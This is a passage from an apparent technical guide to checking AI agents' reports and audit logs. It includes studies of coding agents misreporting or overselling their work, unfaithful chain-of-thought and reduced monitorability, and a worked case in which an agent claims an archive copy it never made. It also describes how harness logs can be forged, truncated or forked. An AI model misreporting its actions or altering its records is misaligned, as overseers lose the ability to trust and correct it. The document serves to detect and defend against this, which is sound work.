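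| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, edits, a commit and a push | Supported |

An unsupported claim may still be true. The tests might pass if somebody ran them, but nothing in the log supports the agent's claim that they passed.

Two other analyses suggest that wrong or overconfident reports are common, although neither gives a rate of false reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, for episodes in which a developer objected to the agent's behaviour. The agent had misreported the state of its own work in 22.6% of the 16,118 episodes found. For example, an agent would say a feature was finished, and the developer would reply that it still failed. The count excludes false reports that no developer noticed.

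The share of misreporting among these episodes rose between February 2025 and April 2026. Tang and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in either group when they separated agents built into code editors from those used on the command line. Misreporting makes up a larger share of command-line episodes, and command-line sessions became more common later in the period, so the changing mix may explain part of the trend.

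Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a model to look for "overselling", which means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports. The model flagged 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and rated 1.8% as severe. The rate was 5.7% in Transluce's own sessions, which suggests that it depends heavily on the users and their tasks. A single doubtful claim is enough to flag a session, even if the agent later corrects it. The failed test above is also a reason for caution about a model's verdicts, though Transluce used a newer model and refined its instructions against hand-checked cases.

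### The "why" field

An operator can check an agent's report that it deleted two files against the log. The agent's stated reason for deleting them needs a different test, because no log entry records why the agent chose those files.

Researchers test whether a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led to the answer. They often ask a model the same question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

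Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect or predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Reasoning that omits some influences can still reveal a planned shortcut. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues found that monitors did better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. Most of the models they tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began to release that month. An operator who relies on an agent's reasoning should therefore retest its monitorability whenever the model changes.

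These findings support using an agent's stated reasons mainly as evidence against it. If the agent on db-2 writes "I'm not sure the service came back" and then reports that reportd is running normally, the first statement is a good reason to doubt the second. Transluce instructs its judge to treat this kind of contradiction as direct evidence of overselling. If the agent admits no such doubt, that is only weak evidence that all is well, since models often leave out what influenced them.

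An agent's reasoning can also contain the same error as its report. In one session described in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a broken tool returned 16 empty answers to questions the agent had asked the user. In its reasoning, the agent named a specific choice the user had supposedly made each time, and it then saved these choices as the user's decisions. Comparing the reasoning with the report would not have exposed the error, but the log showed that the answers were empty.

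Operators often have little reasoning to read. Only 11.5% of the sessions in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* contained separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters, so it was probably a summary. The "why" field on db-2 is a similar one-line explanation.

Even one line can contain a fact the operator can check. For example, a command that lists open files would have disproved the agent's claim that nothing used the debug logs any more. The operator can also adapt the hint experiment by leaving a note in a test copy of db-2 that recommends deleting a particular set of exports. If the note changes which files the agent chooses but never appears in its reasons, the operator knows that those reasons can leave out something that influenced the choice.

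### Linking each claim to evidence

A claim about an action needs different evidence from a claim about an outcome. "I restarted reportd" needs a link to the restart command. "reportd is running normally" needs a link to whatever tested the service afterwards. A harness or reviewer can check a report in six steps:

1. Split the report into single claims and label each as an action, an outcome or something the agent says it did not do.
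2. Link each claimed action to the tool call that performed it, matching the command, the target and the result. A blocked call can't support a claim that the action happened.
3. Link each claimed outcome to the action that verified it. The check must have come after the last change that could affect the outcome, because a test run before the final edit says nothing about that edit.
4. For a claim such as "I didn't touch the backups", search the log for any action on that target. The answer is only as good as the log, which may itself have gaps.
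5. Mark every claim that has no link, and separately mark any claim that the log contradicts.
6. Compare the plan with the log, and list the planned steps that the agent didn't do and the steps it did without planning them.

A link has to show that the evidence supports the claim, not only that it influenced the agent. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' evidence, points out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. On db-2, the list of large files led the agent to the debug logs, but the list doesn't support the claim that nothing used them.

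Under Transluce's instructions, a caveat excuses an untested claim only if it identifies the specific gap, as in "I couldn't test whether reports still load." A general line such as "Let me know if you hit any problems" is not enough.

Software can do some of the work of linking an agent's claims and changes to evidence. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside a coding agent and turns its records into a graph. A "supports" link connects evidence to a claim, and a "checked_by" link connects a change to the test that checked it. In one example, an agent added a function to a software library and ran tests, which passed. It then noticed that it hadn't handled missing inputs, fixed this and ran a second test. The agent's final message reported one passing run, but the graph shows which test covered which part of the function.

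A model infers the links in LEDGER, so they can be wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the original records visible and call the graph an aid to auditing, not a source of truth. They have only two case studies, so they don't yet know whether the graph helps reviewers catch more errors. Links can also make people too confident, as the check marks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study apparently did.

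A harness that controls its own identifiers can rely less on inference by requiring the agent to cite a call for each claim, as in "deleted two debug logs (act-0017)". The harness can then check that the call exists, succeeded and affected those files. The agent can still cite an irrelevant call, so claims about outcomes need closer checking. If a model does this checking, the operator should first test it on claims that a person has checked, then label the links it makes between claims and calls as inferred.

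### The four sentences on db-2

The report on db-2 contains six claims:

| Claim | Type | Evidence | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Archived the old debug logs | Action | No call copied or moved them | No link |
| Deleted the originals | Action | act-0017 | Linked |
| Restarted reportd | Action | act-0018 | Linked |
| reportd is running normally | Outcome | The harness found the service running, but nobody tried to open a report | Partly linked |
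| Disk usage fell from 96% to 71% | Outcome | Harness checks before act-0017 and after act-0018 | Linked |
| No data was lost | Outcome | act-0017 removed two files, and the log shows no copy | No link; evidence against |

The comparison with the plan probably explains the first claim:

- **Planned but not done:** copy the debug logs to /mnt/archive.
- **Done but not planned:** try to delete the whole log directory (act-0016, blocked), restart reportd (act-0018) and save a runbook (act-0019).

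The agent planned an archive copy, skipped it and then reported it as done. The repair score is meant to detect this kind of drift towards the plan. The operator could see from the log alone that no copy exists, but the plan also shows where the false claim may have come from.

A departure from the plan can be justified, as the unplanned but necessary restart of reportd was. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average, and developers were no more likely to correct the code afterwards when the agent had strayed further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). The operator should therefore look first at departures that removed a safeguard, such as the missing copy.

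The display should put the unlinked claims at the top, next to the agent's original wording. The operator of db-2 would then see straight away that /mnt/archive doesn't contain the logs, and could look for them in the nightly backups before those expire.

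## Storing the audit trail so that changes show

Checking an agent's report against the log works only if the log hasn't changed since the run. Anyone who can write to an ordinary log file can also edit it. On db-2, that might include the agent, an intruder, or an administrator who wants to understate the deletion. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) recounts that investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face found attempts to fake, edit or delete evidence in the agents' transcripts.

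An operator can make edits to the audit log detectable, even if some can't be prevented. This protects only the log's integrity, since an unedited log may still be false or incomplete.

### A hash chain on db-2

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. SHA-256, which most agent logging systems below use, produces a 32-byte hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash, so a matching hash is strong evidence that the data hasn't changed.

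A hash stored next to a record offers little protection, because whoever edits the record can recalculate the hash. A hash chain makes each hash depend on all the entries before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. The first entry uses a fixed starting value. For the five most important events on db-2, with invented hashes of four characters, the chain could look like this:

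| No. | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | act-0016: `rm -r /var/log/reportd`, blocked | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | j.ortiz approves call-17 | 3fa1 | b27c |
| 3 | act-0017: deletes debug.log.1 and debug.log.2.gz | b27c | 9d40 |
| 4 | act-0018: restarts reportd | 9d40 | 61ee |
| 5 | act-0019: saves runbook "disk cleanup" | 61ee | c853 |

Suppose someone edits entry 3 so that it lists only debug.log.2.gz, the small file. A program that checks the chain recalculates each hash in turn:

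```
entry 1   recalculated 3fa1   stored 3fa1   pass
entry 2   recalculated b27c   stored b27c   pass
entry 3   recalculated 07d2   stored 9d40   FAIL
```

If the person also replaces the stored hash of entry 3 with 07d2, that entry passes. The check then fails at entry 4, which still gives 9d40 as the previous hash.

The harness has to write each record in one fixed form before hashing it. Otherwise, two programs could store the same disk usage as `96` and `96.0`, or put the fields in a different order, and the hashes would differ even though nobody had changed the data. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids such false alarms with a binary format that fixes the order of fields and the form of numbers.

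### Rewritten and shortened chains

The person who edited entry 3 can also correct the previous hash in entry 4, recalculate entry 4's own hash, and do the same for entry 5. The chain then ends in, say, ab06 instead of c853, and every check passes. A longer chain doesn't make this much harder. Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype takes about 48 microseconds to write an entry, so redoing a million entries would take less than a minute.

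Removing the last entries is even easier. If someone deletes entry 5, the chain ends at 61ee and is still valid, but it no longer shows that the agent saved a runbook.

Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The hash chain exposed the change at nine positions and missed it at the last position, because no later entry referred to the one they had altered. They apparently didn't change the later hashes, so the 90% detection rate doesn't measure resistance to someone who rewrites the rest of the chain.

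Giving another party a copy of the latest hash solves both problems. After entry 5, the harness could send "entry 5: c853" to a server that nobody on the database team can change. The rewritten chain has ab06 at entry 5, and the shortened one has no entry 5, so neither matches. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway for agents' tool calls that supplies its latest hash for this purpose. Kodathala acknowledges that without an outside copy, a privileged user could rewrite the whole table unnoticed.

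An outside copy also exposes a fork, in which someone keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. The developer on db-2 might see a log that records one deleted file while an auditor sees a log that records two. Each version is consistent by itself. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, the chain alone detected none of the forks, and comparing the log with outside copies detected all of them.

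Entries written since the last copy have no such protection. If the harness sends a copy every ten minutes, someone could rewrite the entire record of the cleanup on db-2 before the next copy is sent. Brömme suggests anchoring (sending an outside copy of the hash) immediately for approvals, changes of privilege and other high-impact events, and batching routine messages. On db-2, the harness could send a copy before and after each irreversible change.

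### Signatures and trusted timestamps

Anyone can calculate a hash, but only the holder of a private key can produce a valid digital signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check. If the log's private key is on a separate server, an intruder on db-2 can recalculate the hash chain but can't sign the result.

Whoever controls the key can still sign a rewritten chain. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) states this limit for a system that seals the record of a whole agent run, where no later check will detect a false record signed with the key. An auditor who suspects the operator therefore also needs a copy that the operator doesn't control, even though signed records rank highest on Nian and colleagues' integrity scale.

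To get a trusted timestamp, the harness sends the hash of a record to an outside service called a timestamping authority. The authority adds the time and signs both, without seeing the record. The timestamp proves that the record existed by that time, although it could be older.

This matters for the rule "no deletion without prior approval". The approval time (14:05:52) and the deletion time (14:06:10) both come from the harness's clock, which an administrator could change. The harness could obtain a timestamp for the approval before it runs the command and include that timestamp in the deletion's entry. An auditor would then know that the approval existed by the timestamped time and that the deletion's entry came later. The deletion itself could still have happened before its entry, so the auditor would also want the deletion time from the logs on db-2.

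### Proving one entry among a million

Suppose the developer whose logs are missing wants proof that act-0017 is in the audit trail, and the operator doesn't want to show her everything else. With a chain of a million entries, linking entry 3 to the latest hash means recalculating the 999,997 hashes after it. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter by hashing the entries in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, until one hash remains at the top, the root. With eight entries:

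```
entries   h1   h2   h3   h4   h5   h6   h7   h8
pairs       h12       h34       h56       h78
fours           h1234               h5678
root                  H(h1234 ‖ h5678)
```

To check entry 3, the developer needs the entry, three other hashes and a root that she trusts. She hashes entry 3 and combines the result with h4 to get h34, then with h12 to get h1234, then with h5678 to get a root. If it matches the one she trusts, entry 3 is in the log. The three hashes form an inclusion proof, and they reveal nothing readable about the other entries.

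Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs about log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) measured 448 bytes for 10,000 entries, which is the expected 14 hashes. A similar proof can show that today's log begins with an exact copy of yesterday's, so nobody has rewritten those entries since.

Someone who controls the log can rebuild a Merkle tree as easily as a chain, so the root also needs an outside copy. Agent Flight Recorder seals a tree for every 100 entries and chains the roots together, so one outside copy covers all earlier batches.

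### From Schneier and Kelsey to agent logs

The agent systems of 2026 mostly combine older methods. Seyedkazemi Ardebili traces the linking of timestamps by hashes to Haber and Stornetta. In 1999, Schneier and Kelsey described a way to protect a log on a machine that an attacker might take over. The machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, derives a new key from the old one, and deletes the old one. An attacker who arrives later finds only the current key, so they can't forge earlier entries. The method doesn't protect entries written after the attack, a limit that Bindschaedler and colleagues also accept for their own system.

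In 2009, Crosby and Wallach used tree structures to keep the proofs short. According to Zhang, a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof. Certificate Transparency then applied Merkle trees to the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. Its public logs now cover billions of certificates, and anyone can search them for certificates that a website's owner never requested.

Agent logs differ from these mainly in what an entry contains. Agent Flight Recorder stores the proposed call, the policy decision, the approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources and code behind it, and any delegation from another agent. Zhang's system, PunkGo, builds its Merkle tree on the user's machine, where there may be no service provider to keep a log. NovaFabric combines a signature, a timestamp and a Merkle log for each run. Its export format should let an outsider verify a run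 with standard tools, but no independent party has tried this yet.

### What the protection costs

The measured overheads cover very different amounts of work:

| System | What the figure includes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Writing one entry, with chain, Merkle batches and local preparation of the outside copy | 47.6 µs median; 20.3 µs for a plain log |
| PunkGo | The full path of an action through the system | Under 1.3 ms median; about 400 actions per second |
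| Aegis (Nian and colleagues) | Extracting the arguments, a network round trip, classification and a policy check | 8.3 ms median |
| NovaFabric | Central collection of run records from 314 machines | At most 61.6 requests per second; 26.8 s at the 99th percentile |

The 8.3 ms is about 170 times the 47.6 µs, so most of it probably comes from something other than hashing. Throughput seems a more practical concern than these short delays. In the collection test, NovaFabric lost no records, but its throughput stayed the same as the load rose ninefold, because each worker process handled requests one at a time.

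Bindschaedler and colleagues ran mostly artificial workloads on one computer. When they also replayed 38 real actions by a coding agent, the full system added about 14 µs per entry. Preparing the outside copy at the end of each batch of 100 entries took around 30 ms, but a production system could do this in the background.

### Choosing who holds the latest hash

Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a public blockchain for disputes between organisations. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain, so no single company can rewrite it. The blockchain stores only the root and a link to the previous root.

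| Place for the latest hash | Whom the verifier has to trust | Where it is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write-once storage in a separate account | Whoever controls that account | Checks inside one company |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | A customer or auditor who accepts that authority |
| Public transparency log | The log's operator and those who monitor it | Parties who have agreed on that log |
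| Public blockchain | That the network stays available and keeps its history | Parties with no third party they both trust |

The price of anchoring depends heavily on the network. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a separate network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. They measured the computing work on a test network but assumed the fees. They also didn't run any of the simpler anchors for comparison.

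Bindschaedler and colleagues' main argument for a blockchain is that the two sides don't need to agree in advance on whom to trust. That is only partly true, because a verifier still has to know which blockchain address belongs to the operator's log. An operator that could choose the address after a dispute began could keep two logs and present the more convenient one. They therefore require the operator to publish the address separately. The two sides also need to arrange for the entries themselves to be kept, since a root is useless to a verifier who can't obtain the record.

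For db-2, write-once storage controlled by the security team and a timestamp for each approval would be enough for most disputes. Bindschaedler and colleagues also consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. A blockchain seems worth the extra work mainly if the agent acts on another company's systems and the two companies can't agree on a neutral third party.

### What should not stay readable

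A trail that nobody can change is a bad place for a password. The command `cat /etc/reportd/db.conf` prints one, and a harness that logs the output could preserve it for years and copy it to several servers. The harness should divide what it captures before it writes anything:

| Material | Example on db-2 | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passwords, keys and access tokens | The database password in db.conf | Replace with a marker such as "password removed" before hashing |
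| Personal data | Names of the nine users connected to reportd | Encrypt separately, or record only the number |
| Full outputs and prompts | A listing of thousands of files | Encrypt separately, and keep the hash and a short result in the record |
| Fields needed for routine checks | Command, target, time, class, approval, outcome | Keep readable after masking |

Even the readable fields need care, since a file name such as `smith-medical-claim.pdf` is personal data too.

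Hiding a secret on the screen isn't enough, because the stored copy still contains it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili examined the documentation of 11 tracing tools in June 2026 and found that they either masked secrets in the display or cleaned the data before export. None could prove that the stored record was free of secrets. NovaFabric adds a signed statement that it removed a secret. In its test, the removal rules caught all 14 types of planted credential and left all nine harmless look-alikes intact. The rules had to be repaired before they achieved this result, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili withdrew an earlier measurement because of a fault in the test data. An operator should therefore test removal with the credentials their own systems use.

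A hash can also reveal the text it is meant to hide. If that text is one of a few thousand user names, anyone with the hash can hash each name and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, provided that the random value stays encrypted with the text.

### Deleting data without breaking the chain

Deleting an old entry would break the chain, but privacy law may require the operator to delete personal data. The usual solution is to encrypt the sensitive content, store it separately, and put only its hash in the chain. Destroying the encryption key then makes every copy of the content unreadable, including backups. The hash remains in the chain, so the chain still passes its checks.

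After 90 days, the operator could destroy the encryption key for the list of users connected to db-2. The entry would still show that the agent restarted reportd, when it did so and who approved it. Kodathala's gateway similarly erases the encrypted content of old entries and adds a new entry that records the erasure.

The way the system generates its keys determines whether deletion is final. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive them in two steps, using a standard function called HKDF:

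batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch number)

entry key = HKDF(batch key, entry number)

This lets the operator give an auditor the keys for only three entries out of a thousand. But anyone with the batch key can derive the entry key again, so Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the batch key has to be deleted too. Under their formula, someone with the master secret can also recreate the batch key. An operator who expects to delete single entries would do better to give each one an independent random key.

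Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies European privacy law. The time, account name and target remain in the record and may still identify a person. The operator also has to suspend routine deletion during an investigation, or the evidence may be deleted before anyone has read it.

### Logging everything, and who may read it

Protected records take little space. If 40 agents each act every 15 seconds, they produce 230,400 actions a day. The 512 bytes per entry is the size in Agent Flight Recorder, and the other two sizes are assumptions:

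| Kept for each action | Size | Per day | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action record with its hashes | 512 bytes | 0.12 GB | 43 GB |
| Full output | 20 KB | 4.6 GB | 1.7 TB |
| Full prompt | 200 KB | 46 GB | 17 TB |

Most of the last row is repetition, because each prompt contains the earlier calls and outputs. A harness that stores only what is new at each step avoids this. It can also keep full outputs for a month and action records for a year or more.

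A large log also takes longer to search. In one incident simulated by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant, while a search of a dedicated field returned just that entry. The researchers chose both the incident and the questions, but the result supports recording a few well-defined fields before saving more text.

Access rules should separate action records from full outputs, as storage does. The operator of db-2 needs the action records every day but rarely needs the full outputs, so opening an output could require a stated reason and a second person's approval. The system should record each opening in the trail. The agent should not have permission to change the trail, and usually should not have permission to read it either, since old outputs may contain other people's data. Nobody whose actions are under review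 should be able to destroy keys.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after the system is on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, including the period of each use and the people who verified the result.

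In the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on personal data, can change that period.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the Act after delays in preparing standards and national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems:

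- **2 December 2027** for systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are products covered by the laws in Annex I, or safety components of such products, for example medical devices, toys and lifts.

The original date for Annex III was 2 August 2026, and papers from before the amendment, including Zhang's, still give that date. Legal 500 adds that the new dates don't depend on when standards appear. A system on the market before the date that applies to it generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that AI in machinery is now outside the direct scope of the high-risk rules.

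The agent on db-2 is probably not a high-risk system. Critical infrastructure is on the high-risk list, but that category covers safety components, and a recital to the 2026 regulation excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as automation or efficiency. An agent that ranks job applicants would much more clearly be high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't require a hash chain, so a plain log that is easy to alter could satisfy it.

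Incident-reporting laws may affect the operator sooner. Brömme notes that NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, requires the organisations it covers to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A company can't easily meet those deadlines if it first has to check whether its logs are genuine.

### Standards still in progress

aai-institute's *Record keeping* points out that the AI Act doesn't specify which data to log. Harmonised European standards should fill some of that gap. A provider that follows one benefits from a presumption of conformity with the matching parts of the Act, but only after the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal. In July 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the European standards committee still had to publish the standards for the Act.

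Two standards projects deal directly with logging. prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and its prefix marks it as a draft European standard. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international project on logging by AI systems, but following it wouldn't by itself create the European presumption of conformity. A provider that plans to rely on either should confirm its current stage with the standards body before choosing a log format.

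The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, hosts proposals for agent logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe one draft that defines a JSON format with a SHA-256 hash chain and optional signatures. It has no Merkle batches and no way to disclose some entries without the rest. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them, so a vendor's claim to follow one doesn't mean that its logs meet a standard.

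## Finding actions that the log leaves out

If the agent on db-2 deleted a third file and the harness never logged it, the audit trail would still pass every integrity check, because a hash chain protects only the entries it receives. The checks can show that nobody has changed those entries (integrity), but not that every relevant action has one (completeness). An unaltered entry can also be false if it was wrong when the harness wrote it. Kainan and Hershman note that signatures have the same limit, since a valid signature shows who produced a record but not that the record is true or includes every relevant fact.

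Whoever writes a log chooses what goes into it, so operating systems keep an audit trail that the audited program can't change. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compared coding agents with operating systems and found that agents lack this separation because each agent writes its own audit log. The researchers put a forged entry into saved transcripts of Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. When the sessions resumed, all three agents accepted the entry as a message from the user.

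False entries also occur outside experiments. According to Kainan and Hershman, the independent review of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

### Sixteen frameworks and 28 false records

*Hearsay*, a September 2026 study with further tests added in November, examined who can check a record that a harness wrote about itself. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct doesn't prove that conduct.

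The researchers first examined 16 agent frameworks with public source code, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. They looked for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework, and found none. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind. The other three kept only an append-only log, which the framework itself wrote and could add to but not alter. A model judged each framework by reading its source code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from another vendor gave the same verdict on 15 of the 16 frameworks and also found none that qualified. People who judged the disputed case blind agreed with the first model.

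The researchers then made aider, a coding-agent harness, falsify its own record, to which they had added a hash chain. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a claim that every test had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs, because it covered whatever aider had written.

SWE-agent, another coding agent, produced incomplete records without any tampering. It accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends several at once, or includes an argument that SWE-agent doesn't allow, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for another. It saves neither the reply nor the refusal. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the records of 19 of 28 runs lacked at least one tool call. In total, 37 of 412 calls (9%) were missing:

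- 21 had arrived together with other calls.
- 14 had an argument that SWE-agent rejects.
- Two remained unexplained.

SWE-agent had blocked at least 35 of these calls before they ran, so the records mostly omitted attempts rather than changes to the machine. The equivalent on db-2 would be a log without act-0016, the blocked attempt to delete the whole log directory.

The problem varied by harness and model. Across five harnesses, the researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered records were misleading, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. A reader could not tell from a record alone whether it was misleading.

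### How often readers notice

To test whether a careful reader can spot a false record, the researchers made 115 altered copies of agents' records, each with one item removed, changed or added. Three models judged the copies and the originals one at a time. Twenty people did the same, with three people judging each copy and the majority deciding the verdict.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered |
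| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most altered records but also flagged two in five unaltered ones. If one record in 100 were altered, only about 2% of Gemini's warnings would be correct, compared with about 9% of Claude's.

Omissions were especially hard to notice. Claude caught 39% of them, people 35% and DeepSeek 22%. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful ones, so neither model could tell the two kinds apart.

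The added claim about passing tests was easier to detect, but only when Claude was asked whether the records were faithful. It then doubted all 14 records containing the claim. When asked only what had happened in the run, it repeated the false claim as the agent's report every time.

These rates apply to careful alterations. The researchers revised their method over five rounds, until Claude could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy when shown both versions side by side. Cruder tampering would probably be easier to notice. The three models still correctly identified the fault in the code in 74% to 91% of runs, so the records remained useful for diagnosis.

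### A ledger outside the harness

*Hearsay* proposes adding a second source of log entries instead of improving how the existing log is read. In the study, a proxy logged each request to the model and each reply. A separate recorder logged the processes that started and the files that changed. Together these entries formed a ledger that the harness couldn't edit.

A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record in both directions:

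- **From ledger to record:** an item that appears only in the ledger is an omission by the harness.
- **From record to ledger:** an item that appears only in the record is a fabrication or a changed entry.

For SWE-agent, the refused calls were missing from the record but appeared in the ledger. The model did not produce the sentence about passing tests in aider's record.

| Test | Alterations reported | Unaltered records flagged as false |
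| --- | --- | --- |
| aider writing falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| New records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The test with 64 of 66 is the strongest evidence, because the researchers committed to the rules before the records existed. In the test with 109 of 115, they added some exemptions after reading the records, for text that a harness may legitimately write without sending it to the model. With only the exemptions named beforehand, the program would have flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records.

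The figure of zero false alarms covers only the search for fabrications and changed entries. The search for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, correctly, because those records were missing some SWE-agent calls.

The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to write fabrications that would pass. None of its 65 attempts with new text succeeded, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence did. After a one-line repair, the check caught all 50 attempts in a second round, including 19 that reused genuine sentences, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

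A harness can get false information into the ledger by giving the model the same false information. In one test, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The proxy logged the false result, but the recorder on the machine had the test's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failed result to change. There were no false alarms in 14 control runs.

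The ledger has several limits:

- The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the proxy doesn't see it. One of the two misses in the 64-of-66 test was a change to such an output.
- Whoever controls the ledger can rewrite it. The researchers compared it with the model provider's stored copies, and all 708 calls from the three harnesses matched. A customer with zero data retention would have no such copies to compare.
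- The runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, with one operator.

The most important limit for an operator of servers is that the program didn't try to match each tool call with the processes and file changes it caused. Apart from the exit-code test, the results come from text that passed between the harness and the model. The figure of 64 out of 66 therefore doesn't show how well a team could match an agent's log with the system logs on db-2.

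### Two histories with the same log

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains why no check of the harness's log alone can replace a second writer. The paper deals with claims about many actions, such as "the agent deleted nothing on db-2 without prior approval", rather than the single actions covered in *Auditable Agents*, Zhao's earlier paper with Nian and colleagues.

Consider two possible histories of the run:

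- **History 1:** the agent deletes two debug logs, both with approval.
- **History 2:** the agent deletes the same two logs with approval, then deletes an access log without approval. The harness doesn't log the last deletion.

The claim is true in history 1 and false in history 2, but the harness's log is the same in both. Any check that reads only that log must therefore return the same verdict:

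L₁ = L₂, so check(L₁) = check(L₂)

Zhao calls a check sound if it never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one. Here, a sound check can only answer "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in history 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1. A signature, a hash chain or an outside copy of the latest hash doesn't change this, because each could be identical in both histories.

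It follows that logs written only by the audited party can never establish that every action complied. Support needs an independent record that would look different if there had been a violation. The possible verdicts are:

- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied.
- **Contradicted:** the records establish at least one violation. If the violation is a missing approval, the approval log must be complete for the relevant period.
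- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

One violation is enough to contradict a claim, even if many other records are missing, but supporting the claim requires evidence about every action. In the earlier example of an undecidable rule, the entries lacked a required field. Here a whole entry could be missing, so adding fields to the existing entries wouldn't help.

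The proof assumes that independent writers are accurate, and that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. *Hearsay* shows that a harness can both omit and invent actions. Allowing for invented actions wouldn't make a claim easier to support, but it would weaken a contradiction that depends on the agent's own entry. Zhao's conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For example, a gateway log supports a claim only if the agent can't reach the target by another route.

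### One claim about emails

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with invented records from a firm whose agent emails documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". This statement is too vague to check, so Zhao first specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and their writers, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

The checkable claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Before each email went out, a signed-in person had to approve a permission that named the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server logs the permissions it issues, and a mail gateway logs every external delivery.

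| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
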